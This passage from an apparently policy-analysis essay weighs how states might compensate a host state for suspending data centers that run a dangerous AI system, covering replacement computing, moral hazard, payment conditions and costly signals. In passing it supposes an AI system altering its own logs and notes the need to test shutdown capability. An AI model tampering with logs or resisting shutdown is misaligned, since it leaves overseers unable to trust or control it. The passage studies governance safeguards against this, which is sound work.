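Ukraine wanted replacement power stations, and a host state might similarly prefer replacement computing to cash. Cash could cover a hospital's lost income, but the hospital would still need computing to read patients' scans. In the worked example, half of the work that a suspension affected could be neither moved nor done by hand. If foreign data centers took over enough of this work to reduce that share from half to a quarter, the economic cost would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the compliance threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

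To provide replacement computing, the requesting state would probably have to take machines away from its own customers, which would make its warning more believable. But the host state's hospitals and banks would have to send their data abroad and depend on a government that could cut them off. Moving their work might also move the AI system with it. A sensible arrangement might therefore be to reserve computing for a short list of essential services, test the transfers in advance, and pay cash for everything else.

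### Rewarding states for taking risks

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a state could cut its yearly chance of needing a suspension from 5% to 3% by spending $500 million a year on monitoring its data centers. If a suspension costs the state $60 billion, monitoring saves it an average of $1.2 billion a year. If other countries will pay $50 billion of that cost, monitoring saves it only $200 million a year, and a government that considered only these costs would not pay for it.

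Some states might go further and host risky systems in order to be paid to suspend them. Ukraine threatened to keep Chernobyl running until others paid for replacement power, and Russia threatened to go on dumping radioactive waste at sea until richer countries helped it find an alternative. Such threats have been rare, partly because a state that carries one out usually harms itself too. They would be more tempting if most of the damage from an AI system occurred abroad.

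Requesting states can reduce the danger by paying somewhat less than the full loss, and by compensating only states that met agreed conditions before the emergency. The conditions might require a host state to keep records of its large AI sites, make operators store logs where an AI system cannot alter them, and test its ability to switch the machines off. The host state could recover part of the cost from the company responsible. But every government would know that the others might well pay a state that had ignored these conditions if it was hosting a dangerous system.

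### Refusals that money cannot overcome

An offer of money can reduce suspicion of deceit if a liar would lose by making it, which makes the offer a costly signal. A rival that would gain $20 billion from the halt should not be willing to pay $25 billion for it. If the host state accepted this reasoning, its credence would return to 0.33 and it would not need the full $31 billion. But a host state that thought the rival might gain more than $25 billion would see the offer as proof of how badly the rival wanted the data centers off. A willingness to bear large costs also does not prove that the sender's analysts are right, as the Iraq war showed.

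Payment can also make obedience more humiliating. Domestic opponents could accuse the leader of selling the country's sovereignty. The money would go to the treasury or to companies, and the leader could still lose office. If a $20 billion payment from a rival added $10 billion to the political cost, that increase would cancel half of the payment's effect on the threshold. A payment from an international fund, at the same rate for every member, would be easier to defend.

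A government at war may refuse to suspend computing that its armed forces depend on, however much other states are willing to pay. A government that wants to capture the AI system could accept the payment and still keep a copy.
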